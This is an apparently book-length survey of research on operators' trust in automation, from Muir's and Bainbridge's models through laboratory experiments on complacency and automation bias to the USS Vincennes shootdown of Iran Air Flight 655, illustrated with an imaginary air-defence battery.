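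*Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998) describes the 1996 version of the model as additive, with six components: predictability, dependability, faith, competence, responsibility and reliability. Jian and colleagues objected that questionnaires of this kind came from researchers' theories rather than from evidence about what people mean by trust. They also saw no empirical basis for assuming that trust in a machine is the same as trust in a person, although their survey found that people associate similar words with both.

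Fields had a different complaint, which was that Muir's model includes a general mental picture of others but does not separate or measure dispositions to trust. Some people are more trusting than others, and a person may trust computers in one kind of situation but not another. Two operators could therefore see the same computer make the same decisions and trust it to different degrees, for reasons the model does not explain.

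In 1988, Thomas Sheridan proposed his own list of what makes people trust a command and control system. According to Daly, it includes reliability, usefulness, robustness (the ability to perform in varied conditions), and whether the system makes its intentions clear. The last two matter in air defence. Peacetime use alone doesn't establish that a computer is robust, and an operator who sees a label without the reasons for it has to guess what the computer will do next.

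### Calibrating trust

Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. In Fields's diagram of Muir's model, the operator calibrates trust in a repeating cycle. The operator observes the machine and forms an impression of its persistence, competence and responsibility. This impression produces expectations, which determine how much the operator trusts the machine and what the operator predicts it will do. The operator then compares the prediction with the machine's behaviour and revises the impression. The process depends on feedback. An operator who never learns whether the aircraft labelled "hostile" were really hostile cannot correct a mistaken view of the computer.

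Even with good feedback, an operator's trust can be right on average but wrong in each case. The battery's computer labels about 94 percent of all aircraft correctly. An operator who applies this figure to every aircraft will trust the computer slightly too little when an aircraft is signalling and far too much when it is not. Marvin Cohen, Raja Parasuraman and Jared Freeman addressed this problem in 1998 by defining trust as the perceived probability that a system will be reliable in a given situation. Dzindolet and colleagues thought this model promising but added that an estimate of reliability is not enough to predict whether people will use an aid. Operators also need something to compare the estimate with, such as their own performance by hand. For example, a computer that is right 60 percent of the time is worth using if the operator would be right only half the time.

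Muir followed Rempel and colleagues in expecting trust to rest first on predictability, then on dependability and finally on faith. Armed forces cannot always follow this order. A crew that receives a new system shortly before a war must rely on it in unfamiliar situations before seeing much of its ordinary behaviour, so the crew starts with something like faith. Muir and Moray's experiments found the reverse of the predicted order, with faith coming first, but Lee, Yamani and colleagues repeated the work in *Revisiting human-machine trust* (2021) and did not find that faith best predicted overall trust. The 1996 experiments, reported in *Trust in automation. Part II*, gave more support to another part of the model, since operators' trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was.

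Muir also predicted that trust would fall quickly after a failure and recover slowly while the automation worked without errors. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) likewise found that failures change trust more than successes do. But operators do not always act on a change in trust. According to Dzindolet and colleagues, participants in John Lee and Moray's experiments rarely switched between automatic and manual control, even after a fault.

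A sharp fall in trust can be reasonable. Suppose an operator is 99 percent sure that a new computer makes one error in 10,000 decisions, and thinks there is a 1 percent chance that it makes one in 100. If its first decision is wrong, the operator's confidence in the lower error rate should fall to about 50 percent, by Bayes' theorem. Confidence would then take more than 460 correct decisions in a row to return to 99 percent, because both kinds of computer are nearly always right and each correct decision is therefore weak evidence.

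The same reaction is a mistake when the operator already knows the error rate. For example, an operator might know that a computer is wrong once in 20 decisions. If each error cuts the operator's trust by 30 percent, and each success closes 2 percent of the remaining gap to full trust, trust will settle into a cycle between about 0.43 and 0.61, although the computer is right 95 percent of the time. That operator will tend towards disuse. Someone who distrusts an aid may also do the whole task by hand while still checking the aid. Bainbridge cites a study by Arye Ephrath in which performance was worse with a computer's help for this reason.

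### How many interventions?

Whether a supervisor must intervene more often as automation improves depends on how reliable each component is and how many components one person supervises. If an operator supervises n components, and each needs an intervention on average once every m hours, then:

interventions per hour = n ÷ m

The demand on the operator rises if n grows by a larger factor than m, and falls if n grows by a smaller one. In the table below, the components are launchers, each with its own computer, and all the figures are invented.

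| Design | Launchers per operator | Hours between interventions, each launcher | Interventions per 100 hours on watch | Minutes per hour available for each launcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Improved, small crew cut | 10 | 100 | 10 | 6 |
| Improved, large crew cut | 40 | 100 | 40 | 1.5 |
| Very reliable | 40 | 10,000 | 0.4 | 1.5 |

In both improved designs, each launcher is ten times as reliable as in the early one. With 10 launchers, the operator has to intervene half as often as in the early design, and with 40, twice as often. With 20, the operator would have to intervene as often as before.

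Each operator may have to intervene more often even when the force as a whole needs fewer interventions. A force with 400 launchers of the early design needs 200 operators, who together make about 40 interventions an hour. After the large crew cut, 10 operators make 4 an hour between them, so each remaining operator intervenes twice as often as before.

More frequent interventions leave the operator less time to follow each launcher, and so less of the current knowledge that Bainbridge considered essential. Problems are also more likely to overlap. If each takes ten minutes to resolve and they occur independently, the chance that another arises during that time is about 3 percent in the early design and 6 percent after the large cut in crew. If a raid makes problems 20 times as frequent, these chances rise to about 49 and 74 percent. However, the launchers may not fail independently. If all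 40 run the same program, a single error in it could affect all of them at once.

Bainbridge quotes H. W. Sinaiko, who observed in 1972 that people let a computer do most of the task assignment when they were not busy, but overrode it much more often when they were. An operator who behaves this way in a raid adds manual work when they are already busy.

Rare interventions are also difficult because skills and knowledge fade between them and alarms become harder to believe. With the very reliable design, the operator intervenes about once every 250 hours on watch, and once every 10,000 hours for any given launcher. Suppose each launcher's alarm detects every real problem but also goes off by mistake once every 1,000 hours. After the large crew cut, an operator hears 40 true alarms and 4 false ones in 100 hours, so about 91 percent are true. With the very reliable launchers, the operator still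 hears 4 false alarms but only 0.4 true ones, so about one in 11 is true. The alarm works as well as before, but the operator has good reason to doubt it. Dzindolet and colleagues describe this as the "cry wolf" effect, in which people ignore an alarm that has often been wrong, and mention evidence that telling people how trustworthy the alarm is can reduce the effect.

The remaining interventions are likely to be the hard ones. Bainbridge wrote that automation can make the difficult parts of a job more difficult by taking away the easy parts. Suppose 90 of every 100 problems take the operator one minute each and the other 10 take ten minutes each, for a total of 190 minutes. If a computer handles all the easy problems, the operator intervenes 90 percent less often but still spends 100 minutes. If lack of practice then makes each hard problem take 19 minutes, the operator is as busy as before.

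### If the automation were reliable enough

One objection is that a sufficiently reliable machine does not need a person to step in, so it matters little how well the person could do it. Bainbridge accepted part of this. She recommended automatic shutdown where shutting a process down is simple and cheap. Where a failure develops within seconds and without warning, she thought only a reliable automatic response would work, because even an operator who had been following the process closely could not react in time.

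A simple calculation also supports the objection. Suppose operators of the early launchers catch 90 percent of failures, while operators of the very reliable ones are so out of practice that they catch only 20 percent. The early design then has one uncorrected failure per 100 hours of operation, and the reliable design has one per 12,500 hours. The reliable design is safer unless its average uncorrected failure does more than 125 times as much harm as the early design's. Bainbridge's ironies therefore give little reason to keep unreliable machines, but more reason not to count on a human backup when calculating how safe a system is.

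The difference in harm could still be large. Designers may not have foreseen the failures that remain, and a weapon that shoots down a friendly aircraft does far more damage than one that freezes and needs restarting. Judging whether the more reliable system is also safer therefore requires knowing how much harm the failures do, as well as how many there are.

It is also hard to know whether a machine is reliable enough. If failures occur at a constant rate, a trial without failures has to last about three times the claimed interval between failures to give 95 percent confidence in the claim. Showing that a launcher fails less than once in 10,000 hours would take about 30,000 launcher-hours without a failure. An operator with 40 launchers would see that many in 750 hours on watch. But peacetime hours would provide little evidence about how the launchers behave when an enemy is jamming the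 radar or sending decoys. The crew would need what Muir called faith to rely on the launchers in battle.

A machine can also follow an instruction correctly and still need correcting. Dzindolet and colleagues begin with the crash of an American Airlines Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995. The crew typed part of the code for a navigation beacon ahead of them, and the flight computer listed the nearby beacons that matched. They chose the first one on the list, which was at Bogotá, dozens of miles behind them. The computer turned the aircraft towards it, and the aircraft hit a mountain. A more reliable autopilot would also have followed the mistaken instruction. Someone had to notice that the turn made no sense, and the crew had little time.

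Bainbridge gave two further reasons to expect people to stay involved. Some kinds of operation are not worth the cost of automating, and the public may not accept a dangerous system with no human role. People kept for either reason may still be unable to intervene effectively. If an armed force keeps an operator mainly to reassure the public, the operator may be responsible for stopping a bad launch without the practice or information to recognise one.

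Automatic shutdown, the simplest of Bainbridge's remedies, is of limited use in air defence. A battery that holds its fire whenever the computer is uncertain protects friendly aircraft but leaves the airfield open to attack. The battery resembles her example of an aircraft in flight, which someone or something has to stabilise because it cannot stop. She wrote that a process should not be built if it can fail very fast, no reliable automatic response is possible, and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

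## Experiments on trust, monitoring and takeover, 1992 to 2026

Muir's account of trust implies that operators will trust automation that seems competent, use it more and check it less. It also implies that a failure will reduce their trust quickly and that error-free operation will restore it slowly. Since the early 1990s, researchers have tested these predictions in simulated factories, cockpits and ships, usually with students as the operators.

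### The orange juice plant

Lee and Moray published the first of these experiments in 1992. They wanted to know how operators' trust changes over time, and whether those changes affect how they run a plant. According to Dzindolet and colleagues, participants controlled a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant for two hours a day over three days. They could easily switch each of the plant's three subsystems between automatic and manual control. One subsystem failed periodically in both modes. At the end of each session, participants rated their trust in the automation and their confidence in their own manual control.

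Trust changed partly as Muir predicted. John Lee's doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), reports that the effect of a fault on trust spread over several trials. According to Jieun Lee's summary in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020), trust was lowest when a fault first appeared, then recovered while the fault continued, but not to its earlier level. Recovery during a fault is surprising on Muir's account, but participants may have learned to allow for the fault.

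Participants' behaviour changed much less than their trust. Some preferred manual control and others automatic, and they seldom switched even after a failure. Dzindolet and colleagues consider this inconsistent with Muir's hypotheses, but participants had little reason to switch, because the faulty subsystem also failed under manual control.

Lee and Moray's explanation was that operators compare their trust in the automation with their confidence in themselves. Pak, Rovira and colleagues (2016), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, state that people often forgo automation when their self-confidence exceeds their trust in it. Suppose the operator of the imaginary air-defence battery rates trust in the computer at 90 out of 100 and confidence in working by hand at 50. After the computer mislabels an aircraft, trust falls to 70, which is still above 50, so the operator leaves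 the computer on. A colleague with a self-confidence of 80 would switch to manual after the same error. Trust can therefore fall sharply without visibly changing what an operator does.

In the second of the four experiments in John Lee's thesis, an equation combining trust, self-confidence and each person's bias towards one mode accounted for 60.9 to 86.5 percent of the variation in the use of the three automatic controllers. The third experiment, with different faults, gave a similar result. But if a participant stays in one mode for a whole session, that bias alone predicts their behaviour well, so the percentages do not show how much trust contributed. In the fourth experiment, participants checked controllers more often when they distrusted them, which supported another of Muir's ideas.

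### The milk plant

Muir and Moray published two experiments in 1996 in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*. Both experiments used a simulated plant that heated raw milk. Milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius went to an output vat, cooler milk recirculated, and hotter milk burned and went to waste. Operators tried to produce as much good milk as possible. They controlled the heating by hand and could run the pump by hand or automatically.

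Muir and Moray found a high positive correlation between operators' trust in automation and their use of it. Operators took over by hand when they distrusted the automation, and monitored it less when they trusted it more. Their trust depended mainly on how competent they perceived the automation to be. These findings support Muir's model.

Any sign of incompetence reduced trust, even if it had no effect on the plant's output. Distrust of one function of an automatic component also spread to another function of the same component, but not to a separate component. If air-defence operators reacted the same way, a crew that caught the computer mislabelling aircraft might also doubt its choice of launcher but go on trusting the radar. Doubting the launcher choice would be sensible if it depended on the same faulty program as the labelling, and would lead to disuse if it did not.

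Jieun Lee rebuilt the plant and repeated the procedure with 12 male students in Japan. The pump could deliver exactly the requested amount, 10 percent more, or an amount that varied randomly around the request. Its display could be accurate or have either kind of error. Each student completed four runs in each of the nine combinations. Lee excluded three students who failed to maintain the level in the main vat and crashed the plant.

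The students ran the pump automatically 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 11.67 percent in the original study. Trust still correlated with automatic use, but only at 0.31, which accounts for about 10 percent of the variation. The correlation came from 324 ratings by only nine people, three of whom always used the automatic pump and three of whom never did, so it may reflect a few people's lasting preferences more than the effect of a change in trust.

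Trust in the rebuilt plant also depended more on the display than on how well the pump worked. Students gave the pump an average trust rating of 83 out of 100 when the display was accurate and 75 when its readings varied at random. Errors in the pump's response had no significant effect on overall trust. Jieun Lee suggests that people had become more used to automation since the 1980s, that the students found manual control difficult and lacked confidence in it, and that culture may have played a part. A second repetition, with engineering students, gave some support to the self-confidence rule. They used the automatic pump 26 percent of the time when their self-confidence exceeded their trust and 36 percent when their trust was higher.

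### Complacency

The plant experiments relied on what people said about their trust, but *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) measured how many of the automation's failures people caught. Forty participants used a flight simulation in four 30-minute sessions. They steered a target with a joystick and managed fuel by hand while a computer monitored the aircraft's systems.

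A report for the US Navy, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), describes this procedure in detail for a group of 24 adults. Each ten-minute block had 16 malfunctions, and each malfunction pushed the pointer on one of four gauges away from the centre. The computer corrected most of them. When it missed one, the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key. For some participants, the computer corrected 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block, or 87.5 percent. For others, it corrected 9, or about 56 percent. For the rest, it alternated between the two rates. The researchers told everyone that the computer was not completely reliable.

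Participants whose computer alternated in reliability soon caught more than 80 percent of the malfunctions it missed, far more than those whose computer had constant reliability. In the 1993 paper, the difference became substantial after about 20 minutes. The researchers called the poorer monitoring complacency, and thought that when automation's reliability doesn't change, people decide early how well it works and then stop questioning that judgment.

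When monitoring was the participants' only task, they caught failures very efficiently, and constant reliability did not make them worse at it. The other tasks were therefore part of the cause of the missed failures. A person who must also steer has good reason to look at the gauges less often, so "complacency" may make a decision about where to look sound like a character flaw.

The result only partly supports Muir. If people monitor less when automation seems more competent, participants whose computer was 87.5 percent reliable should have missed a larger share of its failures than those whose computer was 56 percent reliable. The Navy report found no significant difference between these groups.

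A consistent computer with a less attentive operator can catch more malfunctions than a variable computer with a more attentive one, so inattention is not a reason to make automation less consistent. A computer that alternates between the two rates catches about 72 percent of malfunctions on average. If its operator catches 80 percent of the rest, together they catch about 94 percent. A computer with a constant rate of 87.5 percent would match this if its operator caught 55 percent of what it missed, and one with a constant rate of 95 percent would do better even if its operator caught nothing. Inattention matters most when automation is reliable enough that operators turn their attention to other things, but not reliable enough to work alone.

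The Navy report also contains some evidence about takeover. For the last 20 minutes, the computer stopped detecting malfunctions. Participants who had worked with constant reliability then caught more malfunctions than before, but still fewer than those whose computer had alternated in reliability. In a separate experiment, 24 young adults worked by hand for ten minutes, with one task automated for the next ten, and then by hand for another ten. Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant loss of performance after the return to manual control. But each group had only six people, and skills have little time to fade in ten minutes. The experiment shows that a short period of automation does not always cause the out-of-the-loop problem, but it cannot test Bainbridge's concern about months of monitoring.

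### Failures that almost never happen

A computer that misses two malfunctions every ten minutes is much less reliable than most operators would expect. Researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory studied more reliable automation in *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019). Their 96 participants watched three automated displays that were 70, 85 and 95 percent reliable. They failed to detect the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, and did worse under a high workload.

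Participants' detection of failures barely depended on a display's reliability. Eye tracking showed that they spread their attention almost equally across the three displays, although one failed six times as often as another. Foroughi and colleagues concluded that people trust a set of displays as a whole by default. In Muir and Moray's work, by contrast, operators' distrust of one component did not affect their view of another. This may be because it is easier to tell a pump from a valve than to keep track of how reliable each of three similar screens is. A supervisor of many identical launchers would have the same difficulty as with the screens.

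In *Near-Perfect Automation* (Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues, 2023), 73 participants supervised three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made only two errors, one miss and one false alarm. The miss was identified by 34 percent of participants and the false alarm by 67 percent. A false alarm is probably easier to catch because the automation points to something the operator can check. After a miss, nothing on the screen prompts the operator to look. In air defence, a wrong label of "hostile" is a false alarm, and an attacker that the computer overlooks is a miss.

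Trust rose among participants who did not detect the failures and fell among those who did. This fits Muir's idea that operators compare what they expect with what they see. That comparison can mislead them, because an operator who overlooks an error counts it as a success. Suppose a computer is right 98 percent of the time and its operator notices a third of its errors. The operator will see one error in 150 decisions instead of one in 50, and may reasonably conclude that the computer is more than 99 percent reliable. If the operator then checks less often, they will notice even fewer errors.

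Other experiments have found that trust and attention move in opposite directions. *Automation to autonomy* (Sato, Chancey and Yamani, 2025) found that participants' trust rose as they gained experience of an automated agent's behaviour, while their attention to the signalling system declined. Muir would expect this pattern, but attention also declines during a long watch for reasons unrelated to trust, so the two changes can happen together without one causing the other.

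### Seeing the computer's answer first

In experiments for the US Army, Dzindolet and colleagues tested whether people accept an answer that they could check for themselves. Students viewed about 200 photographs of terrain at Fort Sill, an Army post in Oklahoma, for three-quarters of a second each. About half the photographs contained a soldier in varying degrees of camouflage.

In one experiment, a computer aid showed students its answer, "present" or "absent". The students knew that the aid was right 60, 75 or 90 percent of the time, depending on their group. They had no time limit for giving their own answer, and then rated their confidence in it.

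The students' probability of error was 0.27 when the aid was wrong and 0.13 when it was right. Dzindolet and colleagues calculated these figures with signal detection theory, as one minus the area under a curve of hits against false alarms. On this measure, guessing would score 0.5, and someone who always copied the aid would score 1 when it was wrong and 0 when it was right. The students were far from always copying the aid, but their error roughly doubled when it was wrong. The researchers regard this as misuse caused by automation bias.

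Misuse was the more likely error when there was an opportunity for it, but it may not have caused most of the mistakes. The table uses 0.27 and 0.13 as ordinary error rates, on the assumption that they apply equally to all three aids.

| Accuracy of the aid | Errors per 100 photographs when the aid is wrong | Errors per 100 when the aid is right | Total | Total if the student always accepts the aid's answer |
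|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | 10.8 | 7.8 | 18.6 | 40 |
| 75 percent | 6.8 | 9.8 | 16.5 | 25 |
| 90 percent | 2.7 | 11.7 | 14.4 | 10 |

With the best aid, most errors come from rejecting correct answers, and a student would do better to accept every answer the aid gives. With the worst aid, the student's own judgement removes more than half the aid's errors. Training people to be more sceptical would help with the worst aid but could do harm with the best.

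In a related set of studies, the students gave their answer and confidence rating before they saw the aid's answer. After 200 photographs, the researchers told some of them how many errors they and the aid had made. The students then chose whether their own answers or the aid's would count on ten randomly selected photographs, and they received a 50-cent cafeteria coupon for each correct answer. Even among those who had learned that the aid was far more accurate, 81 percent chose their own answers, which is an example of disuse. When asked why, nearly a quarter of the participants in one experiment wrote that they trusted the aid less than themselves, which again fits Lee and Moray's comparison between trust and self-confidence.

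Dzindolet and colleagues say they have only indirect evidence that the order of the answers turns misuse into disuse, because the contrast is between separate studies. The studies also measured different things: students in one could use the aid's answer in each decision, while those in the other chose once between all their own answers and all the aid's. People might rely on a suggestion about a blurred photograph but still dislike handing over the whole task. For the battery, the results are better grounds for an experiment than for a design. Operators could classify some aircraft before seeing the computer's label, and researchers could compare their errors with those made when the label comes first. A crew facing a ballistic missile wouldn't have time for the extra step.

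### Finding the hostile ship

An operator watching a radar screen collects evidence over several minutes, rather than all at once as from a photograph. Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, studied how people make judgements from evidence that builds up this way, using a simplified naval display. They recruited 128 people online and excluded two who appeared inattentive. Each participant moved a ship among six others, one of which was hostile. The hostile ship either hunted the participant's ship by closing the distance or shadowed it by copying its movements. Participants had to identify the hostile ship and its behaviour by moving their own ship and watching how the others responded.

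With six ships and two behaviours, a guess is right about 8 percent of the time, and in earlier experiments people without help were right about half the time. The new experiment added an aid that highlighted the ship most likely to be hostile. The aid was imperfect but much more accurate than an unaided person. Participants often followed it and became faster and more accurate, but they still didn't detect hostile ships as well as the aid made possible.

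Half the participants also saw a sentence explaining why the aid had chosen that ship. The explanation had little effect on any aspect of performance, though Muir's account gives reason to expect it to help, because people who understand an aid's reasoning can better judge its competence. Patton and colleagues had noted beforehand that people already busy with a difficult task may not pay attention to a written explanation. A similar line of text beside the label "hostile" might do little for an operator tracking several aircraft.

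### What people say and what they do

Most evidence for Muir's central prediction, that people use the automation they trust, depends on questionnaires. Stephanie Drzakowski tested the prediction with 253 undergraduates, who searched X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives and could use an automatic screener. Trust in the screener and feelings towards it both significantly affected whether the students used it and how they monitored it.

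The US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory (USAARL) obtained a different result with professional aviators. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (USAARL report 2026-01), tested 17 Army aviators with an average of 2,188 flight hours. Each completed four computer trials of about five minutes, simultaneously monitoring systems, handling communications, tracking a target and managing resources. The aviators could automate any task whenever they liked, or when a drop in their performance triggered a prompt. The automation was 70 percent reliable in two trials and 90 percent reliable in the other two.

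The aviators completed a questionnaire on their general tendency to trust automation before the trials, and another on their trust in this system after each trial. The two measures were related, but neither predicted how long the aviators used the automation, whether they turned it on at their own initiative or whether they accepted a prompt. Whether the automation was 70 or 90 percent reliable did not affect their use of it either.

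The type of task mattered more. Aviators chose to automate resource management in 59 of 68 trials and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. They were more likely to accept a prompt when their workload was high. Every additional 10 percent of automation use was associated with about one more point on the task score, but the aviators did not find the work easier. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators kept monitoring the automation while it ran.

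This is weak evidence that trust and use are unrelated. If each person counts once, an experiment with 17 people has a little over a one in five chance of detecting a correlation of 0.31, the figure Jieun Lee found. Raising that chance to 80 percent would take about 80 people. The study can therefore rule out a very strong relationship more confidently than a moderate one. The aviators also had four tasks and little time, so they may have automated whatever needed help most, regardless of how much they trusted the aid.

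How much people say they trust automation seems to be only a modest guide to how much they use it. It should predict use best when people can choose freely between two workable modes, as in the milk plant, and worst when one mode is the only way to keep up. A crew that reports distrust of its computer on a questionnaire may still not override it during a raid. A record of when the crew accepted or overrode the computer's recommendations, and whether it was right to, would be more informative.

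Ratings of situation awareness have a similar problem. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) reported an experiment with 18 postgraduate students and research staff at Cranfield University in Britain. Participants monitored either a self-driving ground vehicle or an aerial drone. After about ten seconds, up to three other vehicles or drones converged on it. Participants then had unlimited time to report how many there were, where they came from and in what order. They used cameras alone, a vest that vibrated to show the direction of each hazard, or both.

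Participants rated their awareness lower and their workload higher when they monitored the drone than when they monitored the ground vehicle. Hazards could approach the drone from 14 positions at three heights, and the ground vehicle from eight positions at one height. With cameras alone, the average awareness rating was 21.3 for the ground vehicle and 16.0 for the drone. The vest raised the drone rating to 21.5, with or without the cameras, and did not add to the workload.

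People therefore rated their awareness higher when they felt vibrations and saw nothing than when they watched the camera feeds. Much of this difference comes from the questionnaire's scoring, which adds ratings of understanding and available attention, then subtracts a rating of how demanding the situation is. In the drone trials, lower demand accounts for nearly three-fifths of the vest's advantage over the cameras. A blank screen is less demanding than four video feeds, but that does not mean the person knows more. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which this kind of rating reflected confidence more than accurate knowledge.

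The experiment suggests that adding aerial vehicles to an operator's job may increase the effort of monitoring, even when the screen shows only one vehicle at a time. It did not measure trust or include a takeover task, so it does not test Muir's predictions about either.

### From students to combat crews

None of these experiments put a person in charge of a weapon in combat. Students in the soldier-detection studies stood to lose a 50-cent coupon, while an air-defence operator may kill a friendly crew or let an attack through. Jieun Lee observed that students made relatively little effort to understand the pasteurisation plant, and recommended testing experienced operators. Experts also have mental models that students cannot build in a few hours of practice, so they may recognise an implausible answer that a student would accept.

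Expertise does not remove every effect, however. Dzindolet and colleagues describe a 1994 study by Charles Layton, Philip Smith and Elaine McCoy, in which many pilots who received a poor route from an automated aid explored fewer alternatives than pilots who received no suggestion. Like the Naval Research Laboratory's participants, the Army aviators responded little to differences in reliability.

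Failures are also far more common in simulators than they would be in a good operational system. Foroughi and colleagues' near-perfect automation failed twice in 40 minutes. Their 73 participants watched for a total of about 49 hours, so if the automation had failed once every 1,000 hours, the researchers would probably have seen no failures at all. Operators on real watches have more training than these participants, but they may wait months for an error and then have to recognise it when tired or under attack. These differences would have opposite effects, so nobody can tell from laboratory results whether a crew would catch more or less than 34 percent of misses.

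Comparisons between conditions are more useful than the percentages. If people catch fewer misses than false alarms in a quiet laboratory with failures every 20 minutes, designers have good reason to test whether crews have the same difficulty. Armed forces could do this by inserting simulated errors into exercises and recording what operators notice. These tests would still not include an enemy who studies the automation and tries to cause the errors operators are least likely to catch.

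## The Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns, 1988 to 2017

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. In each case, people were supervising an automated air-defence system and had the authority to hold its fire.

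### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks many aircraft at once with a long-range radar. Aegis also recorded what the radar detected and which buttons most operators pressed, so investigators could compare the crew's memories with the data. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry. His report is in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), along with comments by General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, and Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

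The crew of the Vincennes had reasons to expect an attack. Iran and Iraq were at war, and in May 1987 the Iraqi air force had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, by mistake. Afterwards, American commanders told captains in the Gulf that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. In late June 1988, Iran moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civilian airport, and intelligence reports warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend. On the morning of 3 July, Iranian gunboats fired on the ship's helicopter. By 06:43 Universal Time, the Vincennes was firing on the boats.

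Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai at 06:47. It stayed inside a civilian air corridor, but the corridor led towards the ship. Distances in the table are in nautical miles.

| Time | What Aegis recorded about the airliner | Events on the ship |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles away at 900 feet, sending a civilian code | The crew classify it as "unidentified assumed hostile" |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | An operator reports a military code, and the crew label the aircraft an F-14 |
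| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship tells the regional commander it will fire at 20 miles unless the F-14 turns away |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | Captain Will Rogers holds fire, and the warnings continue |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Late in this minute, an operator starts reporting that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54:00 | 12 miles, 12,370 feet | Rogers turns the firing key five seconds later |
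| 06:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | Two missiles hit the airliner |

Rogers learned of the aircraft about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire, and the gunboats took up much of his attention during that time. One of the ship's guns had jammed, so the ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other. The turn sent equipment falling in the control room. When an officer said the aircraft might be commercial, Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgment.

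From 06:49, the Vincennes broadcast warnings on the military and civilian distress frequencies, but nobody answered. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably not listening to the civilian frequency, because he was climbing and had to talk to two air traffic control centres. Fogarty also found that the standard warnings did not make clear to pilots which aircraft the ship was calling.

### How a climbing airliner became a descending fighter

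The F-14 label came from Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), a system that sends a radio query to an aircraft and receives a coded reply. The ship's identification supervisor saw a reply with code 1100, which Iranian F-14s had used. Aegis never attached this code to Flight 655. The supervisor had selected the airliner on the console as it left the runway, but a separate IFF indicator kept querying the area where the airliner had been. That area had to be moved by hand, and the supervisor left it near Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds. Atmospheric conditions that day could have allowed a reply from a military aircraft parked at the airport to reach the ship.

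Investigators could not fully explain the reports of falling altitude. The tactical information coordinator, who made most of them, had the correct altitude on a console. Fogarty suggested that the coordinator might have confused altitude with range, or read out only the range. As the airliner approached, ranges of 11, 10 and nine miles would then have sounded like altitudes of 11,000, 10,000 and 9,000 feet. Another crew member remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet. The airliner passed through that height as it fell, 33 seconds after the missiles hit.

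A change of track number may also have confused the Vincennes crew. The ship first labeled the airliner track 4474, then adopted the number 4131 from a nearby frigate, USS Sides. A British ship later used 4474 for a friendly attack aircraft about 110 miles away. At 06:52, one operator on the Vincennes called up track 4474 for five seconds, and the console showed its speed as 448 knots. The ship's report after the shootdown gave the supposed F-14's speed as 445 knots, although the airliner was flying at about 385. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up in the data link because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131. An operator could still have used the old number by mistake, but the similar speeds may also be a coincidence.

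The displays made these errors harder to catch. Four large screens, each 42 inches square, showed every aircraft's position, course and speed, but could not show its current altitude. To find it, someone had to select the aircraft and read a number on a small console display. Rogers had selected the gunboats instead, so for the altitude he relied on the officer beside him, who relied on the coordinator. Crist pointed out that the officer beside Rogers had the correct altitude on the console in front of him and did not check it.

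The crew of the USS Sides judged the same aircraft more accurately. One crew member thought it was a civilian flight, and another judged it no threat and noted an altitude of 11,000 feet. Their task was easier because the airliner was not heading for their ship.

### More automation or better displays?

Fogarty called Aegis's performance excellent and wrote that if Rogers had relied only on the computer's data, he might not have fired. Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines*, which reported on the leaked findings, also blamed the sailors who had misread the radar data. On this reading, the case supports more automation, because the computer had the right altitude and code, and the errors entered when people read the figures and passed them on by voice.

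This supports automating the reports more than automating the decision to fire. Crowe noted that Aegis could not identify an aircraft's type, and that its radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. Regional orders required ships to label every aircraft coming from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy", a practice Crist later moved to correct. A computer that followed this rule, and treated an unanswered warning as a sign of hostility, might have fired on Flight 655 even with perfect data. Crowe thought that even without the F-14 label, Rogers would have had to treat the aircraft as a possible attacker.

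Others blamed the displays and stress. A Navy psychiatrist and a Navy physiologist concluded that after the report of a military code, the coordinator had unconsciously distorted the data to fit an expected attack, which they called "scenario fulfillment". The coordinator also thought the ship's anti-air warfare coordinator was weak and inexperienced, and began to take the lead. The recordings give some support to this opinion. In the last minute before launch, that officer pressed the firing controls several times, and the console kept displaying a message to select a weapon.

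Crist wanted the Navy to study the effects of stress on crews in battle simulations. Crowe asked for large screens that showed whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, and for more work on separating crucial information from the rest. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal, while Crowe doubted that this one item was decisive. A display of the aircraft's change in altitude might have saved 290 people if Crist was right, but on Crowe's view the rules for classifying aircraft and the lack of time mattered more.

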